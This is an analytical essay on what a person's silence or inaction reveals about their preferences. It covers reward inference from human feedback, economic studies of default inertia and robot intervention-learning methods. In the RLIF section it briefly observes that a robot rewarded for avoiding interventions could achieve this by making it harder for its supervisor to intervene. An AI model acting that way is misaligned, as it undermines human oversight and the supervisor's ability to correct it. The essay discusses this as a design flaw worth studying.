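Loftin and colleagues recruited volunteers at a university and from online groups about dog training. In the first study, 71 of 126 people finished training at least one dog. In the second, which had a much higher proportion of experienced dog trainers, 26 of 43 did. For a further set of studies, they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 25 cents, plus a bonus if the dog learned the task well. A robot, snake or arrow sometimes took the dog's place.

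They classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. The shares below combine the two volunteer studies, and the first three of the paid ones.

| Habit | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Paid workers (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 41% | 86% |
| Mostly only praises | 55% | 11% |
| Mostly only punishes | 3% | 1% |
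| Rarely responds | 1% | 2% |

The 2014 paper labels the volunteer figures as participants, but the figures are higher than the number of people who took part. The later paper counts them as sessions. In the first study, volunteers with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on praise.

Inaction means approval only when a trainer mostly punishes, a habit that appeared in 10 of 746 sessions. In more than half of the volunteer sessions, inaction was a sign that the dog had got it wrong. An assistant that treats silence as consent would have misread most of these trainers.

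The proportions probably do not carry over to someone with a kitchen robot, though. The trainers had sat down to teach, they were watching every move, and punishing took no more effort than praising. The counts also exclude people who gave up before finishing, whose inaction most needs explaining, and paid sessions in which the agent learned less than half the task.

To compare learning speed, Loftin and colleagues wrote two algorithms that score praise as +1 and punishment as −1 and choose the action with the highest average. One ignores inaction, and the other counts it as 0. In the first study, the dog learned the task perfectly in 53 per cent of sessions with SABL, 17 per cent with the algorithm that ignores inaction and 19 per cent with the one that counts it as 0 (p < 0.01). SABL also needed fewer steps to get three quarters of the task right.

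SABL was set to assume equal rates in that study, so it also ignored inaction. The result therefore doesn't show that modelling inaction helps. SABL's advantage came from treating feedback as evidence about which action is right instead of as a quantity to average, and perhaps from counting only the trainer's last response to each action, which let her correct a mistake.

The second study tested the effect of interpreting inaction by comparing I-SABL with the same version of SABL. The dog learned the task perfectly in 50 per cent of sessions with I-SABL and 23 per cent with SABL (p < 0.01). The two were about equally fast until the dog had three quarters of the task right. I-SABL was faster only after that, which is consistent with the need for explicit feedback before inaction becomes useful. In about three quarters of these sessions, the trainer began by mostly giving only praise, so the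 benefit came largely from learning that inaction meant "wrong". Hardly any trainers in either study used inaction to mean "right", so there is little evidence on whether people benefit in that case.

A trainer's habit can also change during a session. In the first study, trainers kept to one habit in 85 per cent of sessions, and the most common switch was from mostly praising to responding to both correct moves and mistakes. One participant described ignoring mistakes throughout but rewarding correct moves only at random once the dog had improved, so doing nothing gradually stopped indicating a mistake. I-SABL cannot represent this change because it fits a single pair of rates to the whole record.

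*Teaching is a Process* (2026) classifies the ways people say they would teach a robot and lists withholding as a signal in its own right. A teacher may hold back to encourage independence or to test whether the robot has learned. Her inaction then depends on how far the lesson has progressed, and she may do nothing after a mistake to see whether the robot will recover.

### Later tests

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested whether instructions can determine what a teacher's silence means. They showed 26 people videos of the game Pac-Man and had them mark each move as correct or bad, or say nothing. The teachers said nothing about roughly 30 per cent of moves. After the teachers had judged two videos without guidance, the researchers told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that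 it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The teachers then judged the same videos again, mirrored so that few would recognise them. A learning program used each person's judgements to help it play.

Treating silence as "good" produced the best play, even with teachers who had just heard that silence would mean "bad". *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance*, the survey that described the +0.5 scheme, cites this experiment as showing that instructions can change what silence means. The instructions changed how useful the feedback was, but the best way to interpret it stayed the same.

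Cederborg and colleagues are cautious about the result because the videos showed the experimenters playing, so most moves were better than random. A learner that received "good" for every move also did better than one that received "bad" for every move. Even if silence carried no information, treating it as approval would still have helped. In Bayesian terms, the improvement that seems to come from the likelihood (the evidence from silence) could have come from the prior that most moves are good. The same could happen with an assistant that usually does well. Reading silence as consent would look accurate on average, and the errors would be concentrated in the cases where the assistant had done badly.

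Another weakness of SABL is that it classes every action as either right or wrong. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) objects that people who are unsure of the best action will often praise one that is close to it. In the paper's model, praise becomes less likely and punishment more likely the further an action is from the one the trainer prefers, and the remaining probability is assigned to no feedback. The learner estimates how quickly the probability of praise falls with this distance, as well as how often the trainer responds.

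They tested this with 40 people training a virtual dog and 40 students teaching a lamp how bright to be for reading, watching videos and talking. With the lamp, their algorithm needed an average of 6.0 steps to learn the preferred brightness for each activity. I-SABL needed 8.2, and an algorithm that scored a lack of feedback as 0 needed 14.7. Their algorithm also outperformed both others in the dog study.

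However, students who wanted to give the lamp no feedback had to click a button marked "No Feedback". This kept the data clean because nobody could be silent by accident, but it also meant that withholding a complaint took as much effort as making one. He and colleagues measured silence from people who were unsure or only half satisfied, and could not have observed someone who disliked the light but couldn't be bothered to say so.

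### Where the cost would appear

SABL has no parameter for the cost of objecting, but a high cost would appear as a high μ₋. The woman with the rearranged kitchen never praises the robot, so her μ₊ is 1. In the earlier example, with a cost of objecting of 2, she objected on 12 per cent of mornings if she disliked the arrangement and 0.25 per cent if she liked it. SABL reproduces both figures when μ₋ is about 0.88 and e is about 0.02. Inaction then favours "likes" by 1.13 to 1, the same ratio as the cost-adjusted formula gives.

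A learner can get some of the benefit without knowing the cost of objecting. The earlier record of nine quiet mornings and one objection made an assistant that assumed objecting had no cost almost certain that she liked the kitchen. If the assistant instead treats every pair of rates as equally likely beforehand, as I-SABL does, and sets e at 0.05, the same record favours "she dislikes it" by about 3.9 to 1. That is weaker than the 16 to 1 an assistant would get if it knew the cost, but it favours the right answer because the assistant allows for the possibility that she rarely objects.

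SABL's rates stop fitting when the cost of objecting changes. Suppose an update adds an undo button, and the cost falls from 2 to 0. The cost model predicts that she will now object on 88 per cent of the mornings when she dislikes the arrangement, so a quiet morning favours "likes" by 7.4 to 1. To match that, SABL would need μ₋ at 0 and e at 0.12, but it has no way to derive those numbers from the old ones. (The error rate e has to rise because accidental objections are more common when objecting is free.) With the old rates, the assistant would keep treating a quiet morning as almost no evidence that she likes the arrangement. I-SABL would eventually correct the rates, but it gives every past morning equal weight, so a year of silence from before the button existed would slow the correction.

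SABL makes the same mistake if the cost stays at 2 but the robot does something she minds more. With μ₋ estimated from misplaced mugs, SABL predicts that she would also do nothing 88 per cent of the time if the robot threw out her good knives. If her gain from objecting to that were 3 instead of 1, the cost model would predict only 12 per cent.

Loftin and colleagues came closest to varying the cost of objecting by making the dog cry out when a trainer punished it, which presumably makes punishing less pleasant. In the two groups of paid workers who trained this dog, 24 per cent of sessions mostly used only praise, compared with 14 and 10 per cent in the corresponding groups with a silent dog. We would expect this shift if trainers disliked making the dog cry out, but the differences among the conditions with the larger bonus were not significant (p = 0.35), and the researchers could not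 tell who had their speakers on.

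## Telling a high cost of objecting from contentment

Most of the calculations so far simply gave the assistant the cost of objecting. A real assistant would have to estimate it from the same record of objections and quiet mornings that it uses to work out what she wants. That record can't settle both, and the proof takes two lines. In the Boltzmann model with a cost, the chance that she objects depends only on D − c. For any number k:

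Replace c with c + k, and every D with D + k.

Then (D + k) − (c + k) = D − c, so every probability of objecting stays the same.

Suppose β is 2 and she objects on 12 per cent of mornings. She may dislike the new kitchen (D = 1) and find that objecting costs her 2, or she may like it (D = −1), have no cost of objecting, and object only by mistake. Any record of her mornings is equally likely under both accounts, so even ten years of observation would not change the assistant's odds between them.

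The record does set a lower limit on D. If the cost of objecting is never negative, D is at least the value the assistant would estimate by assuming zero cost. Someone who objects on 88 per cent of mornings must have a D of at least 1, so she dislikes the kitchen. For someone who objects on 12 per cent, D is at least −1 and could be anything above that. The assistant can therefore infer dislike from frequent objections, but it needs some independent reason to think the cost is low before it can infer contentment from rare ones.

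### Why behaviour underdetermines wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns her wants into actions, biases included. An observer sees only her policy, meaning what she would do in each situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply output the policy.

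Someone who never comments on her kitchen might want nothing in particular and keep quiet out of routine, she might want to keep quiet, or she might hate keeping quiet and reliably do whatever she hates most. Each explanation pairs a preference with a way of acting on it, and all three fit her behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. Watching her in more situations need not help, because the observer in their proof already knows her complete policy. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function compatible with her behaviour for which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

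In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy for having too many, doesn't identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and reward function, and argue that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. Putting a minus sign in front of both also adds very little length, so "she wants the old kitchen and pursues it sensibly" is about as simple as "she wants the opposite and pursues it backwards". They conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people want or how rational they are, and that these can't come from observation.

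There is a good reply to the argument about simplicity. A degenerate pair contains the whole policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. If the shortest description of someone's behaviour uses her real wants and limitations, then the sensible pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair has to be complicated because it must specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But that doesn't show it is more complicated than the alternatives, a step they present as a conjecture. Even if the reply succeeds, the reversed pair is only slightly longer than the right one, so simplicity gives only a weak reason to rule out the opposite of everything she wants.

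The ambiguity matters more for the assistant than for a physicist who only wants to predict what happens. One could object that the argument would also discredit physics, because any history of the universe can be explained by laws that do nothing and starting conditions that contain everything that ever happens. But the physicist can make predictions without correctly separating laws from starting conditions. The assistant has to decide what to do, and the two accounts of the woman who objects on 12 per cent of mornings imply opposite choices about the kitchen, even though they predict her behaviour equally well.

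People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. If so, a designer could try to build the same assumptions into an assistant. Asking the user directly doesn't remove the need for them, because the assistant still has to assume that she answers honestly and knows what she wants.

The Boltzmann model is itself an assumption of this kind. With a positive β, it rules out the woman who keeps quiet whatever she wants and the woman who acts to get the opposite of what she wants. Apart from the scale set by β, only k remains undetermined, which is a far smaller problem.

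### Making it cheaper to object

The two explanations of the 12 per cent predict different behaviour from her if objecting becomes easier. Suppose the robot's maker has accepted complaints only through an online form. It then replaces the form with a one-click button, and her rate of objecting rises from 12 to 88 per cent.

The log odds of objecting, the natural logarithm of P(object) / P(nothing), equal β(D − c). They were −2 with the form and are +2 with the button, a rise of 4:

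β(D − c_button) − β(D − c_form) = β(c_form − c_button) = 4

D cancels out, so the rise measures only how much the cost of objecting has fallen, in units of 1/β. If one click has zero cost, the new log odds are βD = 2. The assistant can therefore conclude, without knowing β, that D is positive and she dislikes the arrangement.

With β at 2, three people who were indistinguishable under the form respond differently to a free button:

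| Attitude to the new kitchen | Cost of the form | Objects with the form | Objects with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it (D = 1) | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| Indifferent (D = 0) | 1 | 12% | 50% |
| Likes it (D = −1) | 0 | 12% | 12% |

At 88 per cent, we can conclude that she dislikes the kitchen even if clicking has a small cost, because any cost only makes D larger. The assumption that clicking has no cost matters more when objections increase but stay below half. If her rate had risen from 2 per cent to 12, she might like the kitchen and sometimes press the button by mistake, or she might dislike it and still find complaining awkward, however few clicks it takes.

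The test needs little data when the effect is this large. With 30 mornings before the change and 30 after, the 95 per cent margin of error on a rise of 4 is roughly 1.6 either way, if the mornings are independent.

The estimate assumes that her gain from objecting stays the same. An update that adds a button may also change how the robot arranges kitchens, or she may have grown more tired of the spices in the meantime. The button may also work better than the form did. If nobody ever answered the form and the button restores the old kitchen within the hour, she has more to gain by objecting, and the rise of 4 reflects both that improvement and the reduced effort. The estimated cost would then be wrong, though the assistant would still be right that she wants the old kitchen back.

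β has to stay the same too. A button on the phone's home screen is easy to press by accident, and carelessness pulls every rate towards 50 per cent. If D − c is −1 and β drops from 2 to 0.4, objections rise from 12 to 40 per cent with no change in either wants or costs. Carelessness alone can't take the rate past half, which is another reason to trust a rise to 88 per cent more than a rise to 40.

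A new button also reminds her that complaining is possible, so some of the increase may come from the reminder and may fade. Objecting must also not become rewarding in itself. Someone who liked the kitchen at D = −1 would press the free button on 88 per cent of mornings if the maker apologised for each complaint with a gift worth 2 units to her.

Finally, the analyst has to do the calculation separately for each person. Suppose the cost falls from 2 to 0 in a neighbourhood where, again, half the households dislike the new arrangement by one unit and half like it by one unit. The pooled objection rate rises from 6 to 50 per cent, which is an increase of 2.7 in the log odds, but each household's log odds rise by 4. An analyst using the pooled figures would underestimate the cost of the form by about a third.

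### When she has not noticed

All of this assumes that she knows what the robot did. Let a be the chance that she notices on a given morning. She objects only if she notices, so

P(object) = a / (1 + exp(−β · (D − c)))

The factor a is for mornings when the assistant doesn't know whether she went into the kitchen.

Write q for the Boltzmann part of the formula, the chance that she objects once she has noticed. The likelihood ratio for a morning of inaction is then

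(1 − a · q_likes) / (1 − a · q_dislikes)

The top can't exceed 1, and the bottom can't fall below 1 − a, so one morning's inaction can never multiply the odds of "likes" by more than 1/(1 − a). That limit is 2 if she notices half the time and 10 if she notices nine times in ten, however strongly she would feel about the change and however easy it is to complain.

For an objection, the ratio is (a · q_dislikes) / (a · q_likes). The a cancels, so an objection from someone who seldom looks is as strong evidence as one from someone who always does. A cost, by contrast, makes objections stronger evidence as well as rarer. In the earlier example, a cost of 2 meant that she objected on only 12 per cent of mornings if she disliked the kitchen, and each objection favoured "dislikes" by 48 to 1. If objecting is free but she notices the kitchen on only 13.5 per cent of mornings, she objects just as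 rarely, but each objection favours "dislikes" by only 7.4 to 1. Silence favours "likes" by about 1.1 to 1 in both cases, so an assistant could interpret silence correctly and still badly misjudge the strength of an objection.

The test with the button can also mislead if the person doesn't always notice what the robot did. Suppose a woman dislikes the kitchen by one unit and notices it half the time. When the button makes objecting free, her objections rise from 6 to 44 per cent. An assistant that assumes she always notices would calculate a D of about −0.1 and conclude that she barely cares, when the true value is 1. The two objection rates aren't enough to determine her preference, the cost of objecting and her attention. Evidence about whether she opened the cupboard would help, and the robot may be able to collect it without asking her.

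### Options she does not know she has

Someone who doesn't know about the off button can only do nothing, even if she sees the misplaced pan. A robot that assumes she could also press the button is making the kind of error that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* studies. A robot can sometimes detect such an error because the person does something it had assumed was impossible, and the paper recommends that it then fall back on safe behaviour. Inaction is unlikely to reveal the error, because the robot already counts doing nothing among her options.

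The paper's main experiment used four 20-by-20 gridworlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her choice set. The robot then inferred the reward function twice, once using her real choice set and once using a wrong one. Regret here is how much worse the robot's route was with the wrong set than with the real one, so negative regret means the mistake helped. Each row covers 24 runs with randomly generated choice sets.

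| Options the robot assumes | Could she choose the best one? | Robot's usual error | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | Too confident | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | Too confident | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | Not confident enough | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to the route. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst almost 25. In an example of how this happens, the person could only choose between two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. Of all the routes the robot thought she had considered, this one was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot concluded that she wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

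If she dislikes what the robot is doing but doesn't know about the off button, her case belongs with the fourth row, because the robot assumes she has an extra option and that option is the best one. The error looks fairly mild on these figures, and the paper suggests that designers err towards assuming a large choice set. That suggestion doesn't apply here, because it relies on the person having at least two options, so that she has turned down something worse that is also in the robot's larger set. A woman who doesn't know about the button can only do nothing, so she hasn't turned down anything. The robot takes her to have chosen doing nothing over pressing the button, when pressing it would have been better for her, and so it updates directly away from the truth.

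The error in confidence is also reversed. The robot should learn nothing from her inaction, so any confidence it gains is too much.

The paper proves that the errors in the first two rows cancel on average if she would choose the same thing from either set and the robot is as likely to overestimate her options as to underestimate them. Neither condition is realistic for the off switch. She would choose differently if she knew about the switch, and designers, who know about every button they install, are much more likely to overestimate people's options than to underestimate them.

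A further test, in a fifth gridworld, used a more realistic blind spot. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because a goal suggests a finish to people. The best route avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, so it never occurred to her. She demonstrated a long route through lava instead, and the robot inferred that she had considered the better route and rejected it. Overlooking that one option was enough to produce a regret of 0.67.

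An assistant can use the same factor a to allow for an owner who may not know about the button, where a is now the chance that she knows. She either knows or doesn't, so the limit of 1/(1 − a) then applies to her entire history of inaction, not to each morning separately. If 80 per cent of owners know about the button, the limit is 5 to 1.

### What economists infer from people who keep the default

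Economists face the same problem when people stay with an insurer, a savings plan or a supplier that they could leave. They call this tendency to keep the default "inertia" and often express it as a switching cost, the amount that would explain why people stay.

Handel's 2013 study of health insurance compared two groups of employees at one employer after premiums for comprehensive cover went up. He describes it in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). People who joined in the year of the increase were choosing a plan for the first time, while many who had joined a year earlier had the comprehensive plan as their default. The groups had about 1,500 people each and were almost identical demographically. The newest employees were much less likely to take the comprehensive plan at its higher price. Using a model that also accounts for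 health risks and attitudes to risk, Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year in forgone benefits.

This is the button test, run across people instead of over time. Newcomers have no default to keep, so their choices show what similar people already on a plan would choose without one. The comparison assumes that both groups want the same things, but a year on a plan could change what people want. Someone who has found a doctor she trusts has a reason to stay that a newcomer lacks, and the estimate would count some of that preference as inertia.

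*Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* finds a large effect in a public marketplace as well. Using data on individual consumers, it estimates that inertia costs on California's exchange for private health insurance equal 44 per cent of average premiums, and that removing inertia would lower average premiums by 13.2 per cent because insurers would have less market power. This can be a problem for methods that rely on a change in cost, because when leaving gets easier, sellers may change what they offer, which also changes what people gain by leaving.

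Carroll, Choi and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied what happened when a large American financial company stopped making new employees choose whether to join its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to enrol. Only 5 per cent ignored the form, although there was no formal penalty for doing so. The company then switched to a telephone system, under which new employees had to call a number to join and anyone who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

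The study compared 2,231 people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998. After three months, 69 per cent of the first group had enrolled, against 41 per cent of the second. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The second group took 30 months to reach the first group's three-month enrolment rate.

These figures give a rough estimate of how strongly inaction indicates that someone doesn't want to join. Suppose that 69 per cent of each group wanted to enrol, and that everyone who enrolled in the second group wanted to. Then 28 of every 69 people who wanted to join had done nothing after three months, along with everybody who didn't want to. People who didn't want to join were therefore about 2.5 times as likely to have done nothing as people who did. But because most people wanted to join, 47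 per cent of those who had done nothing would have enrolled if the company had made them choose.

The estimate is less certain because other things also changed in 1997. The company added loans and new investment funds. Carroll and colleagues think these made the plan more attractive, so that the true effect of requiring a choice is larger than 28 points. They couldn't separate that effect from the effect of moving from paper to the telephone. Under the old system, people who missed the 30-day deadline also expected to wait until January for another chance, but that could explain only a first-year gap, and the gap lasted much longer.

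The form may have pressured people into saving. The two groups left the plan at indistinguishable rates, which might suggest that those who had to choose didn't regret enrolling. But staying in is the default once someone has enrolled, so this evidence also relies on inaction.

Economists disagree about what a switching cost of this size measures. If changing health plans took ten hours, $2,032 would be about $200 an hour, which is hard to believe as the price of paperwork. Some of it may reflect the work of comparing complicated plans, and some may be procrastination. Some may also come from people who never looked at the new premiums, an effect that belongs in a rather than c.

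In the model that Carroll and colleagues propose, the time cost of opting out varies from one period to the next, so a sensible person may wait for a convenient day. People may also be present-biased, giving extra weight to whatever happens now. To adapt this to the kitchen, suppose that telling the robot where everything belongs takes ten minutes, that the misplaced pan wastes one minute a day, and that she counts any time after today at half its value. Objecting today takes ten minutes. If she waits until tomorrow, she loses one minute today and counts the ten minutes as five, for a total of six, so she puts it off. She faces the same choice tomorrow and puts it off again. An observer who assumed that she gave every day of the year equal weight would see her lose 365 minutes to avoid a ten-minute conversation, and would infer that her cost of objecting was more than six hours.

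The 401(k) evidence suggests that effort isn't the whole explanation, because filling in a form is hardly less work than making a telephone call. But this isn't decisive, because the form came in a packet with others that new employees were legally required to return. Completing one more was probably little trouble, and the human resources department reminded people who forgot.

The right policy depends on which explanation is correct. If people stay put because changing takes real effort, they may be doing what is best for them, and pushing them to decide uses up their time. If they are procrastinating, a deadline helps them. Carroll and colleagues judge people's welfare by the preferences they would have without present bias. They find that requiring a choice is best when people procrastinate a lot and need very different savings rates, while a lack of financial knowledge favours automatic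 enrolment. Treating the bias as a mistake rather than as part of what people want is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because no enrolment data could establish it.

A robot that can put the kitchen back by itself has less at stake in this dispute. Her effort would be zero, so what it needs to know is D, whatever the reason she kept quiet. Defaults offer a way to learn D that doesn't require a free button. Suppose that in some weeks the robot uses the new arrangement unless she objects, and in others it uses the old one unless she objects. Her gain from objecting is D in the first case and −D in the second, while the cost is the same. Subtracting one set of log odds from the other gives

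β(D − c) − β(−D − c) = 2βD

This time the cost cancels, leaving her preference. With β at 2, D at 1 and c at 2, she objects to the new kitchen on 12 per cent of mornings and to the old one on 0.25 per cent. The assistant can tell which she prefers by which one she complains about less. This still works if she often fails to notice the arrangement, as long as she is equally likely to notice either one. Estimating how much she minds takes longer, because she objects to the old kitchen only about once in 400 mornings.

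Reversing the default gives a less complete answer when the data cover many people but only one decision each. Suppose 40 per cent of employees save when the default is not to save, and 90 per cent when the default is to save. If nobody does the opposite of the default because it is the default, 40 per cent save either way, 10 per cent don't save either way, and the other half follow the default. Among those who choose the same thing under both defaults, four in five want to save. The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck showed in 2020 that extending such a figure to everyone requires knowing how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the default. Otherwise, the share who want to save could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent.

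## Models of when a supervisor takes over from a robot

Someone supervising a robot can object several times a second, by pushing its arm or taking the controls, whereas an employee with a savings plan may face one decision a year. In an afternoon, the supervisor passes up thousands of chances to object. An intervention is an objection in which the supervisor takes over control. Robotics researchers have built several models of when people intervene, and these differ greatly in how they treat moments without an objection.

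Suppose a robot is carrying a mug to a shelf in a series of small steps. The first 80 steps go well. Then the mug catches on the edge of the shelf, and the robot keeps pushing for 20 more steps before the supervisor takes the controls and lifts the mug clear. She didn't intervene during any of the 100 steps, but she almost certainly didn't approve of the last 20.

### Pushing the arm

In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed a model in which objecting has a price. A robot arm carries a cup, and a person nearby can push the arm at any time. The reward at each moment is

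r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is a list of features of the motion, such as the cup's height above the table. The robot has to learn θ, which is how much each feature matters to her. The force of her push is u, and λ sets how much she minds pushing. She chooses her pushes by the Boltzmann formula, with effort included in the reward.

Not pushing is one of her options, so in principle it is informative. In a simplified case, suppose that lowering the cup by a distance z gains her g · z and costs her λz² in effort. The Boltzmann formula (with β at 1) then gives a bell curve of pushes centred on g/(2λ). Inaction favours "she is happy with the height" (g = 0) over "she wants it lower" by a factor of

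exp(g² / 4λ)

With g at 2, the ratio is 55 to 1 if pushing is easy (λ = 0.25), 2.7 to 1 if λ is 1, and 1.3 to 1 if pushing is hard (λ = 4). As in the kitchen example, inaction is weaker evidence when objecting is harder.

The robot can't evaluate every possible push while it is moving, so Bajcsy and colleagues use an approximation. They treat each push as a hint about the path she wants, and bend the robot's planned path in the direction of the force. They also simplify the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which covers all the pushes she might have made, by assuming that the best path is close to the planned one. The effort term then no longer depends on θ and drops out, which leaves a simple update:

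new θ = old θ + α · (features of her path − features of the robot's path)

The constant α sets how far each push moves the estimate θ. If she doesn't push, the two paths are identical, so θ doesn't change. Although the original model includes a penalty for effort, a robot that uses the approximation learns nothing from inaction.

The approximation omits the factor exp(g² / 4λ) because it assumes the planned path is the best one, where a small push would gain the supervisor nothing and g is zero. If she has a reason to object, g is not zero.

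Dropping effort also affects how the robot interprets pushes. In the simplified case, the g that best explains a push of size z is 2λz, so a light push from someone who finds pushing hard can indicate as strong a preference as a heavy push from someone who doesn't. The update that drops effort gives the light push less weight.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, who corrected a robot that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. People spent less effort and less time pushing a robot that learned from their pushes than one that gave way and then returned to its old path (p < 0.0001 for both). The researchers had shown participants the desired motion and asked them to achieve it with as little intervention as possible. The study therefore measured how well the robot learned from pushes, and couldn't show why someone might put up with a motion they disliked.

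*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the same work, states the further assumption that every push improves on the robot's path. It also describes a version that treats each push as a correction to a single feature, because someone who lowers a cup may tilt it by accident.

### Inaction as "good enough"

Other early methods let the supervisor take over completely and then trained the robot to copy her. One of them, HG-DAgger, learned only from the periods when she was in control. In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argued that a robot trained this way learns to recover from bad situations but not to avoid them. To learn to avoid them, it also has to learn from the periods when nobody intervenes.

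They make three assumptions about the supervisor. She considers some combinations of situation and action good enough. She leaves the robot alone while it stays within them, even if she would have acted differently. As soon as it goes outside them, she takes over and brings it back.

The robot learns a cost score for each action in each situation, and her behaviour puts limits on the score:

- During the quiet part of a run, the score must be no higher than a threshold B.
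- During the last part of the robot's run before a takeover, it must be above B.
- While she is in control, her action must score lower than every alternative.

The training penalty for breaking one of the first two limits grows with the score's distance from the threshold B. If B is 0, a step where the supervisor doesn't intervene has a penalty of 0.5 if it scores 0.5, and none if it scores −3. Inaction therefore lowers an action's score no further than B, so the robot never learns from it that an action was the best one available.

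Reading inaction as "good enough" is more modest than reading it as approval, and it fits the cost of objecting fairly well. If she never makes mistakes, inaction shows only that D is no greater than c, and c can be counted as part of the threshold B. But the robot aims to stay where she doesn't intervene. If taking over is a nuisance, "good enough" includes a lot of behaviour she dislikes, and the robot has no reason to improve on it. A single threshold also assumes that taking over is equally easy in every situation.

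The second limit allows for people reacting late. It applies to a fraction of the robot's run, which the designer chooses. A fraction of 0.2 correctly divides the mug run into 80 steps that count as good enough and 20 that count as bad. But with the same fraction, a run of 1,000 steps that ends in the same 20-step jam would have 200 steps that count as bad, even though 180 of them were harmless. A supervisor's delay depends on what went wrong and how quickly she reacts, not on how long the robot had been running.

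The method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of expert driving. A later version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), acknowledges that people's criteria for intervening are not explicitly known and describes its model as coarse.

### A penalty for each intervention

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) replaced these limits with a reward. The robot's last action before an intervention scores −1 and every other action scores 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to cause as few interventions as possible. The supervisor doesn't need to be skilled, because the robot learns from when she takes over and need not copy what she does next. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car should learn to avoid getting into that position, rather than to brake hard at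 the last moment.

A quiet step scores 0, but the algorithm also counts the rewards that follow it, multiplied by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, the penalty in the mug run is weighted by 0.82 at the 80th step and by 0.37 at the first. One run therefore lowers the estimated value of every step the robot took. The estimates for the first 80 steps rise again only when the robot has tried those steps in other runs and reached the shelf without an intervention.

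In their mathematical analysis, Luo and colleagues instead give a quiet step 1 and an intervention 0. This produces the same behaviour in a task that never ends, since adding 1 to every score changes no comparison. It would change the behaviour in a task that ends on success, because a robot that earned 1 for every quiet step would score higher by never reaching the shelf. Either way, the robot's goal is to avoid interventions, and one way to do that is to make it harder for the supervisor to intervene.

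Luo and colleagues simulated supervisors who intervened with a probability close to 1, such as 0.95, when their own action was better than the robot's by more than a margin δ, and with a probability of 0.05 otherwise. At those rates, inaction is 19 times as likely when the gap between the two actions is below δ as when it is above, but it doesn't distinguish a gap of zero from one just under δ. The paper describes δ as the supervisor's confidence, but it has the same effect as a cost of objecting.

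Their analysis shows what this tolerance can cost. It puts an upper limit on how far the robot falls short of the best possible behaviour, and one part of the limit is

δ · ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is roughly the share of the time the robot acts differently from the supervisor, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose she lets faults of up to 0.1 pass, the robot acts differently from her half the time, and γ is 0.99. This part of the limit is then 5, on a scale where a perfect run is worth at most 100. Faults too small to justify an intervention can add up because nobody corrects them.

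Luo and colleagues tested whether timing matters by comparing these supervisors with others who took over at random. In the scores below, 100 is the level of a reference expert. The rows show the least skilled supervisor for each task.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers after poor actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
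| Two-legged walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The timing of an intervention can be more useful than the correction that follows. Random takeovers carry no information about what the robot did wrong, so the result of 75 for hopping suggests that some of the learning came from something other than timing. The robots also had a little earlier data and could learn from the supervisor's actions.

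With a person supervising, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100 per cent success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95 per cent success rate. These results show that people timed their interventions well enough for the robot to learn from them, but not that people intervene according to the formula.

### MILE: what she expects, and what it costs her

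None of these methods estimates why a supervisor held back on a particular step. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) estimates this with a formula that includes effort. If a robot is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter, whether a supervisor takes over depends on what she expects the robot to do, since she has to decide before she sees its next movement. She is also more likely to act if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake.

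Let Q(a) be the value of taking action a in the current situation, counting everything that follows. The person first considers what she would do herself, choosing among actions by the Boltzmann formula with β at 1. If her choice is a, then

P(takes over) = Φ( Q(a) − Q(expected) − c )

Q(expected) is the average value of the actions she thinks the robot might take. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the expression in brackets is zero. The difference between the two values is D, the gain from objecting as she sees it. This is the cost-adjusted formula from the kitchen example with a differently shaped curve. The overall probability of a takeover is the average of this formula over the actions she might choose.

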